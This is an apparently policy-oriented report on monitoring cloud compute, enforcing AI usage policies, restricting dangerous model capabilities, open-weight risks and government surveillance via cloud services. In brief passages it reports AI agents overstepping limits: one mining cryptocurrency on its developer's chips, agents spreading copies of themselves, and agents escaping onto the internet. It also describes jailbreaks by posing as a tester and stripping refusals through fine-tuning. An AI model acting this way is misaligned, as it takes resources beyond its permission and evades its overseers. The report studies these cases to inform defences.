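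To find the fraudulent chatbot, a person or a program would have to read its messages. How hard this is depends on what the customer rents. If the provider runs the model, requests and answers pass through its own service. Goemans and colleagues describe a system that would save and inspect particular logs only when an automatic filter strongly indicated a specific misuse, such as work on a pathogen. If the customer rents only the chips and runs its own model, the provider sees neither requests nor answers.

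Cloud providers generally promise in their terms not to look at customers' data without permission, except to keep their systems working or when the law compels them. Reading all customer data would require rewriting those contracts. It would also include conversations with medical chatbots, and EU law gives health data extra protection. A legislature could create a narrow exception. Cloud providers already have legal duties concerning images of child sexual abuse, but a program can check for those by comparing images with a list of known ones. This method would not catch a newly written message that deceives a pensioner, because the message would not be on any list.

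Automated monitoring would be affordable, since a filter with 1 billion parameters that reads everything an 8-billion-parameter model reads and writes adds about an eighth to the computing cost. Human review is more expensive. If a service with a million daily users flagged one user in a thousand each day, and each case took five minutes, reviewers would spend 83 hours a day on these cases, some of which would be false alarms.

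Confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the provider, might allow a compromise between monitoring and privacy. Customers could use it to prove one fact about a job, for example that they had run a required safety test, without revealing anything else. In principle, a customer could also prove that an agreed filter had checked every one of a model's answers. But Heim and colleagues say nobody has fully validated the technique for such proofs in commercial use.

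Goemans and colleagues think combining weak signals is more promising. If a filter flagged possible vulnerability research just as the customer's computing use jumped, the provider might inspect a few logs. It would leave the customer alone if the work fitted a purpose it had already verified, such as running a security firm. Goemans and colleagues still question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Most of them work for Google, a large cloud provider that would bear some of the cost, but their doubts match the problems described above.

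### Stolen accounts and keys

A thief who uses someone else's cloud account passes every identity check, because the account belongs to a genuine customer. The same is true of a thief who uses a stolen API key, the secret code that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI Service to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft investigated and found that the keys had been stolen. Its proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group responsible made thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

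The content exposed the thieves, who probably used too little computing to be detected by the amount alone. If they made 10,000 images at 10^16 FLOP each, ten times the earlier estimate for a gaming card, one H100 could do all the work in about three days. That use would be hard to notice when spread over several business accounts. A customer might spot an odd bill, but a monitor looking for large training runs would have found nothing.

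Microsoft revoked the group's access and strengthened its own security, the news site teiss reported. In December 2024 the company sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court under laws against computer fraud and organised crime, among others. The court let it seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members then speculated about who the defendants were, and that some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. Members also published the lawyers' personal details.

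By February 2025 the company had identified several members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139. It named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to the police in several countries. Some members had made the tools, others had adapted and supplied them, and the rest had used them.

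Microsoft presents the lawsuit as a strong deterrent. The quarrels show that it disrupted the group, but not that the abuse stopped. The group also appears to have targeted other AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, according to teiss. A provider that cancels a stolen key protects only its own service, so shutting such a group out would require the companies to warn each other.

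### AI systems that exceed their authority

At Alibaba, a firewall alarm led the developers to the agent that was mining cryptocurrency. A workload classifier might also have helped. Rahman and Tajdari included cryptocurrency mining among their non-AI jobs, and a provider that knew the chips were supposed to be training a model could have asked why some of them were doing something else.

Classifying workloads would be less useful against an agent that uses its developer's chips to run more copies of itself. The copies would look like ordinary inference, which the chips were probably running already. To detect the copies, the developer would have to compare the running jobs with a list of jobs a person had approved.

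Monitoring a developer's own chips helps little once an agent has escaped onto the internet, as the agents OpenAI was testing did in July 2026. Developers can make escape harder by training and testing their models without live internet access. They can also prepare a central switch that halts any job.

Cutting the internet connection is the stronger of these measures because it works even if nobody has noticed a problem. A halt order comes only after someone notices one, and an agent can run many commands before then. But a model often needs the internet to work for customers, so its developer cannot keep it this isolated after release.

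### Surveillance and concentrated power

Even monitoring that never inspects content collects sensitive information. A rival could benefit from knowing that a start-up has just begun a training run on 5,000 chips. Google builds its own models, while Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to AI developers, so a start-up may be renting chips from a competitor.

Governments may also want the data that providers collect through monitoring. According to Heim and colleagues, the US government ordered Microsoft in 2022 to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts under a foreign intelligence law. A Chinese law of 2017 requires companies to help the intelligence services when told to. A German carmaker might reasonably worry about using either country's providers, and could move its work to a provider that monitors less.

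As their main safeguard, Heim and colleagues propose monitoring only customers who use enough computing power to build or run leading models at scale. That would exclude almost everyone, including private individuals. Providers would keep detailed records to themselves and report a customer only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or the law required it. Governments could get anonymous totals for planning. Contracts would state what the provider collects, how long it keeps the data and who may see it.

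Confidential computing would protect customers' data further, since no government can force a provider to hand over data that the provider cannot read. It would also make content monitoring impossible without the customer's cooperation, so lawmakers have to choose between privacy and monitoring. The choice is fairly easy for large training runs, because providers can still measure chip-hours and power draw without reading the data. It is harder for a fraudulent chatbot, because the evidence of fraud is in the data itself.

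Monitoring could also make large companies more powerful. A provider required to cut off dangerous customers could use that duty as an excuse to cut off a competitor. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a provider may refuse a developer computing power, and a process for appeals. They also suggest that public agencies set standards and support free, open-source tools, because smaller cloud companies would find it harder to pay for classifiers and compliance staff. They expect little effect on competition, since the rules would cover only workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That seems right for customers, but a small cloud company would need the whole monitoring system to serve its first customer of that size.

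Monitoring is most difficult when a developer owns its data centres, because the company would be monitoring itself and would profit from a false report. For such companies, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly a licence that the company could lose. An inspector's own power meter could also help, because its readings would not depend on the company's honesty.

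## Controlling access to models and enforcing rules of use

A company that runs its own model for customers can read their requests, so it can tell a fraudster from a patient asking about a blood test, which would be impossible from measuring electricity use. It can also refuse one request without interrupting the customer's other work. But it has to find a few abusers among millions of users, and it cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded to their own computers.

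### From a written rule to a closed account

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) sets the rules for using the company's Claude models. The current version took effect on 12 November and applies to anyone who sends Claude a request, including through another company's app. It prohibits some uses for everyone and sets extra requirements for uses that could harm individuals. Further guidelines cover consumer chatbots, products for minors and AI agents.

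AI companies sometimes change their rules in response to abuse they have found. Anthropic had caught state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It already banned this, but the rules were spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) combines them into one section on deceptive campaigns, both political and commercial. A single definition is easier to turn into instructions for staff or training examples for a filter.

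Suppose a man wants to use a commercial model to break into a hospital's network. The provider has several chances to stop him:

1. When he signs up, the provider can refuse him if he is in a country it doesn't serve, or ask who he is. Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity for certain capabilities in April 2026, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. The man could use a stolen account, or open several and divide the work between them.
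2. An ordinary account gives him the model with all its safeguards. A security firm that tests hospitals with their permission can apply for more freedom. Anthropic's November policy includes a Cyber Verification Program for such dual-use research, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.
3. The model itself may refuse, because its developer trained it to decline harmful requests. He can try to get round this by posing as the hospital's own security tester or by asking for the attack in harmless-looking pieces.
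4. Separate classifiers score his requests and the model's answers for signs of prohibited use, and can block an answer immediately. A lie that persuades the model may not fool a classifier trained for a different task.
5. A member of staff reads the flagged conversations and looks at what else the account has done. Reports from other users can also start a review. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes these reports and automated detection as the two pillars of its system.
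6. The provider acts on the account. Anthropic may warn the user, slow or limit his access, suspend him or ban him. A banned user can appeal.
7. The provider can refer the case to the police or warn other companies. US providers must report child sexual abuse images they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). For most other crimes, the Stored Communications Act limits what they may volunteer.

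These steps work less well when the man uses another company's app. The model provider sees the app maker's key, and cancelling it would cut off all of the app's users. As Ansari points out, identity checks on companies that train models involve a few large customers, while finished models receive enormous numbers of small requests, many from programs. In practice the app maker has to identify its own users and may have little reason to do so carefully.

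### A thousand false alarms for ten abusers

When abuse is rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service has one million accounts, ten of which belong to abusers. Its detector catches 99% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

The detector flags 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 abusers and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 innocent users. The chance that a flagged account belongs to an abuser is 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000), or just under 1%. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about a hundred innocent people for each abuser.

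Real violations of usage rules can be very rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week in 2026, or about five conversations, broke the company's election rules.

A second stage of review makes a large difference. Suppose a human reviewer checks the flagged accounts, correctly identifying 95% of the abusers and wrongly condemning 2% of the innocent users.

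| Stage | Abusers | Innocent users | Share who are abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Condemned by one reviewer | 9.4 | 20 | 32% |
| Condemned by a second reviewer as well | 8.9 | 0.4 | 96% |

One reviewer would spare 980 innocent people and miss an average of 0.5 abusers. But two-thirds of the remaining bans would be mistakes, so the provider needs either a second reviewer or a much more careful first one. At 15 minutes a case, the first round would take about 250 hours, more than six weeks' work for one person. A second reviewer would need another seven hours for the 29 cases left.

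These figures hold only if each stage makes its mistakes independently. If the detector flags a novelist for asking how a character could get into a hospital's network, a reviewer who sees only that question will probably make the same mistake. The mistake is unlikely if the reviewer can also see the eleven chapters the novelist has pasted in, but this exposes an unpublished novel to a stranger. A second reviewer who sees the same file and the first reviewer's verdict is also less likely to correct a mistake than the table indicates.

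A 0.1% false alarm rate affects far more users if it applies to conversations instead of accounts. If each user has 100 conversations a month, the chance of at least one false alarm per user is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, so the detector would flag about 95,000 of every million innocent users each month. A company that advertises a detector as "99.9% accurate" should have to state whether it measured accounts or conversations.

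A provider can also reduce the harm its mistakes cause. If it responds to a first alarm by blocking one answer or asking for identification, the novelist loses a few minutes rather than their account.

### Whether bans reduce harm

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, more than twice the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the first half of the year. Users filed 52,000 appeals in the second half, and the company reversed 1,700 bans. It also sent 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

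The totals don't show how much abuse Anthropic stopped, because it also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or using Claude from an unsupported country, and it gives no breakdown by reason. The doubling could reflect more abuse, more customers, better detection or stricter rules.

It is also hard to tell from the appeals how many bans were wrongful. About 3% succeeded, but only one in 28 bans led to an appeal. A spammer who has opened 500 accounts won't appeal each time he loses one, and an innocent user may switch to another chatbot.

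Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic connects to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. In another case, criminals stole an AI key from a company they had broken into and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

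Anthropic says it stopped the activity in every case, improved its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. This came too late for many victims. The espionage group had already taken hundreds of gigabytes of data, and the criminals with the stolen key had broken into a French retail chain.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, includes cases of romance scams and four covert influence operations. OpenAI's summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that abusers usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models for different parts of an operation. This matters for bans. After OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that was probably from Russia, the operation returned and used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed meant for other companies'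 models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

There is good public evidence that bans interrupt operations, but little that they reduce total harm. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't tell from them how common a type of abuse is or how often safeguards miss it. To measure the effect of a ban, a company would have to publish how long the abuse went on before detection, how many banned users came back and whether the operation continued with another model. Tracking an operation from one company's model to another's requires competitors to cooperate, since each sees only its own part. A public agency could collect the data from all of them.

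The companies also lose money by enforcing their rules. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and warned that stricter enforcement could slow growth (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026). Some of these customers may have broken only minor rules, but a company with that much revenue at stake shouldn't be the only judge of whether it enforces its rules well.

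### Keeping the strongest abilities for vetted users

A ban comes after at least some abuse, so when a single misuse of an ability could do great damage, developers may restrict access to it from the start. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to release the model widely but to limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

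Such programmes give defenders early access because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. If a hospital's software supplier gets the model three months before criminals do, it can find and repair flaws before they find them. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that, five days before OpenAI's announcement, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, had warned in an open letter of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". The head start only helps if the supplier writes a repair and the hospital installs it, and many hospitals run old software that nobody maintains.

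Some evidence suggests that restrictions on the strongest models work. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the cases it described in September. It credits safeguards that greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Criminals may also have stayed with older models because those were cheaper and good enough. The one case of abuse involving the strongest models was illicit distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another. Distillation gets around restricted release because the copy lacks the original's account checks and classifiers.

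#### The cryptography findings

Developers can also restrict what their own researchers publish. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with the help of Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

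Later discoveries were more dangerous. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

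On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods based on different mathematics. The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so the models don't help anyone develop new attacks.

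Three days later Anthropic banned the use of Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* says the ban also applies to security researchers in the Cyber Verification Program. The company expects the new safeguards to affect fewer than 60 in a million sessions on its Opus model, and admits that they may block legitimate work in number theory and complexity theory. If 60 sessions were affected and ten were real attempts to break encryption, the other 50 would be false alarms. A false alarm would deny a mathematician an answer and perhaps delay a proof, which is minor compared with the harm that broken encryption could do.

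#### Who gets to know

The argument for secrecy is stronger for a weakness in the mathematics of encryption than for an ordinary software flaw. A supplier can often fix a bug in days, but a mathematical weakness means replacing the encryption in every system that relies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If they published the method first, attackers could use it on everyone who switched more slowly.

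Critics object to the power this gives a few large companies. Two companies and the officials they consult increasingly control the knowledge of which encryption is weak, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The companies know which algorithms are weak and can replace those first, but a hospital or a small bank can't, because the statement doesn't name the algorithms. The US authorities have published steps that everyone can take, which reduces the companies' advantage but doesn't remove it.

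Vetting can favour large companies in the same way. A well-known security firm will pass easily, while a talented student who finds flaws in her spare time has no employer to vouch for her. If the firm then finds more flaws because it has the better model, its advantage grows. The government's part in this is also hard to examine, and start-ups can't prepare for rules they have never seen. VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency checks unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

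A better remedy than publishing the attacks would be for developers to publish the conditions for access, let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company, and end each restriction on a set date unless they can justify renewing it. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to continue the research, but it also means that secrecy only delays adversaries.

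### When the model is on the user's own computer

Almost none of these measures work on an open-weight model. The man attacking the hospital can download one and run it without an account, a classifier or a reviewer. The developer may have attached a licence that forbids hacking but can't see whether he obeys it. He can also remove the model's trained refusals cheaply, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat. If he uses a commercial service that hosts the model, the service still has some control because, as Ansari notes, fine-tuning doesn't remove filters that run outside the model.

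In December 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. Restricting a closed model therefore delays wide access to a given ability by months, unless open development slows down. The lag is longer for someone with only a gaming card. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, more than twelve H100s can hold. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can hold a model of perhaps 40 billion parameters if the user compresses it to half a byte per parameter. The lag makes no difference for the month of scam messages described earlier, because an 8-billion-parameter model is enough.

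#### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can remove certain texts before training so that the model never learns what they contain. An attacker then has to supply that knowledge. If the model has the knowledge and is only trained to refuse requests for it, fine-tuning can quickly undo the refusal.

In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models performed poorly on this subject even after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not harm their other abilities.

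The result is promising, but the attack would cost less than $20 at $2 per GPU-hour. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it took 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about nine hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. A determined group could therefore afford to train for much longer, though it would mainly struggle to collect the texts. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that someone included in the request.

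Filtering training data suits narrow subjects that few legitimate users need, such as how to make a pathogen more contagious. It doesn't suit fraud or hacking, because a model learns to write a convincing love letter from ordinary novels and to find security flaws by learning to program.

#### Rules for hosting sites

Most people get open-weight models from a few hosting sites, such as Hugging Face. A site can refuse models built for an illegal purpose, remove them after a complaint, and ask people who download the most dangerous models to identify themselves. This would stop many casual users, who won't search elsewhere for a file that the main sites don't offer.

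Removing a model from a hosting site makes it harder to find but won't stop anyone determined, because a single remaining copy can be shared again. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Hosting sites should therefore check models before making them public.

#### Liability

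A legislature could make developers pay for harm that their released models cause. Developers would then have a reason to test a model before release, including with its safeguards removed, because any competent abuser would remove them.

The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product and then markets it counts as its manufacturer, so a business that removes a model's safeguards and sells it could be liable for defects. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim would also have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This is hard for a hacking victim who doesn't know which model was used, and pointless if the person who modified it is anonymous or has no money.

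Holding developers liable for every misuse of their models would go too far. A university laboratory couldn't insure itself against everything that strangers might do with its model, so only the largest companies could afford to release one.

#### The case for openness

Many users have good reasons to want a model that nobody else controls. A hospital can run it on its own machines without sending patients' records to a foreign company. Researchers can examine the weights directly and repeat each other's experiments. They couldn't have tested data filtering as thoroughly on a model they could reach only through a company's website. Small firms can build products without worrying that a supplier will change the model, raise the price or close their account.

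The argument about dependence grew stronger in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable returned only after about two weeks (Fortune, 2026). A European company that relied on Fable lost access through no fault of its own and had no way to restore it, whereas an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept working.

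Openness also limits the concentration of knowledge and power that critics of the cryptography restrictions object to. But some of the people it harms had no say in the release, such as the patients of a hospital that someone attacks with a downloaded model. A developer that discovers such a danger cannot withdraw an open model as it could a closed one.

The case for withholding a model's weights depends on what the model would add to those anyone can already download. Downloadable models are already good enough to make fake images and scam messages, so withholding another one prevents very little of this abuse and deprives everyone else of the model's benefits. The case is much stronger for the first open model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Developers and regulators should therefore compare each new model, with its safeguards removed, to the models people can already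 download before deciding whether to release its weights.

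## When the user is a government

The controls described so far are mostly designed for cases where a government makes the rules and someone else breaks them. But in mass surveillance, the user may be a government that pays the cloud provider or model developer, or writes the laws these companies must obey.

Mass surveillance also involves both misused computing power and exploitation. An agency needs a lot of computing to monitor a whole population, and an officer who can search everyone's calls can use a secret affair or illness to force someone to become an informer.

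The number of people available to listen used to limit surveillance, and AI removes that limit. A speech-recognition model with 1.5 billion parameters that processes 50 slices of sound per second needs about 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP for each second of audio. At 40% utilisation, about 19 H100s could transcribe a million three-minute calls every hour. That is far below the limit of about 758 H100s in the US rule on remote access. Storing the recordings can be harder than transcribing them, and an Israeli intelligence unit turned to Microsoft for storage.

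### Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers

Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had room on its own servers for the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud. It reported that the unit then stored the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, aiming for "a million calls an hour".

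Leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio. The data may have belonged to more than one unit. Fortune recounted an earlier Associated Press report that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could then check against its own AI targeting systems.

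Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit's archive had helped to plan airstrikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army had no good reason to arrest someone, it found "the excuse" there. Others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Both accounts may be true, since recordings of everyone's calls can be used against attackers and against anyone else. The military said it follows international law and denied that Microsoft had stored or processed its data, though this denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

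Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, the company said it had found no evidence of a breach of these terms, but could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds (Microsoft, 2025). After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators read Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and staff messages, but did not open the customer's files because Microsoft promises its customers privacy.

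Even so, they found evidence that supported parts of the report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information the company could not access (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The bills could show that a customer stored a great deal, but exposing the surveillance required people who knew what the files contained.

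On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some subscriptions held by a unit in Israel's defence ministry, including specific storage and AI services. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been permissible. Microsoft's other work, including cybersecurity, continued.

By then the ministry had probably moved the data. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties alleges that a bulk transfer began on 7 August, the day after the Guardian's article, and that Microsoft helped by raising the limits on how much data the ministry could move. Microsoft replied that the transfer was the customer's choice and had not impeded its investigation. The transfer may not have impeded Microsoft's investigators, since they did not look at the files, but a European regulator who wanted to see them would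 now have to ask Israel.

The consequences for Microsoft lasted longer. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli office was leaving after an investigation into whether the office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of the company's services. In its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises better checks before national-security contracts and describes a new channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. That channel may prove more useful than another contract clause, since staff and other insiders exposed this case.

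On 7 December 2026, two advocacy groups filed a further complaint in the Netherlands with documents from a Microsoft whistleblower. The groups allege that the company's Dutch data centre processes data linked to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). EU regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its global turnover for some violations, or about $11 billion for Microsoft.

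The cut-off made the surveillance more difficult to run but probably did not end it. Globes reports that defence units have moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google, and that the industry believes those companies' contracts are harder to cancel.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

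The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's requests to Claude, so it could not check whether the department respected the limits. It also could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

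Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department answered that military decisions belong to the government and that no supplier should have a veto over lawful ones. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael added that a hostile supplier might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of its limits.

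The government went much further than ending a contract. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and his department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

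#### Two courts, two results

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures before her in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national-security system. By the time she ruled, the government had largely abandoned its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security just before calling it a danger, and that Michael had written "I think we are very close here" about a contract the day after the designation.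 But she said that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law that covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the department did not need to show that Anthropic was an adversary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a security risk. The majority also considered it Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks of new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

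The rulings keep Anthropic out of the military's systems and contractors' work for the military, but remove the legal basis for the wider ban on its business. Neither result is necessarily final. The company said in September that it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling.

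### Should a company limit an elected government?

The case against Anthropic's position rests on accountability. Voters can remove a government that abuses its powers, and courts and legislatures can restrain it in the meantime. Nobody elected Anthropic's directors, who might change the company's terms to please investors or staff. A defence ministry with fifty suppliers could be bound by fifty private moral codes, some of which forbid what the legislature has approved. If only three companies make the best models and all three refuse a use, they have in effect set national policy.

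Uncertainty itself can also be dangerous. An officer under attack may not have time to work out whether a supplier would regard a defensive system as autonomous. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave this problem too little weight. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that declining to sell a service is different from giving the customer orders. The department could buy elsewhere, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

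"Lawful" is also a weak limit where the law hasn't kept up with technology. US agencies have bought Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. When people had to read such records, an agency could examine only a few people closely. A model could combine the records into a profile of each citizen, perhaps without breaking any law. Elections don't protect everyone either, since Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote for the government that recorded their calls.

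These replies justify limits that a company states before signing, because the government can then accept them or go elsewhere, but they don't justify letting a company approve individual operations. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, he was right to object to that arrangement, because a commander should not have to phone a software company for permission. The contract could define any exceptions in advance or have none.

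Even a well-drafted limit protects only the people it names. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance covered Americans, but its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so the terms might have permitted a US agency to build an archive like Unit 8200's. A customer can also avoid one supplier's limit by switching to another supplier, whereas export rules can bind every supplier in a country.

### Export controls based on human rights

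In October 2019, the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List of restricted buyers over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police or other government bodies. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face-recognition firm SenseTime and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek.

The listings came too late to block some of the equipment. In November 2020 the New York Times reported that Intel and Nvidia chips had powered a computing centre in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, since it opened in 2016, and that the authorities used it to process surveillance footage. Listed companies also got round the restriction. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek was renting Nvidia chips it could not buy, and that SenseTime had obtained chips through subsidiaries that were not on the list.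 The November 2026 rule on remote access limits such rentals, but only for large orders.

Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 81 billion in 2021, so the listing did not cripple the company, though revenue doesn't show whether its products became worse or more expensive to make. The listings stopped American companies from openly supplying the Xinjiang police, but there is little sign that they reduced surveillance there.

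The EU's export regulation of 2021 controls products by what they do. It defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed for covertly monitoring people by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Some, such as certain interception equipment, are on a list and always need a licence. For an unlisted item, the procedure is this:

1. The exporter investigates the buyer and the intended use.
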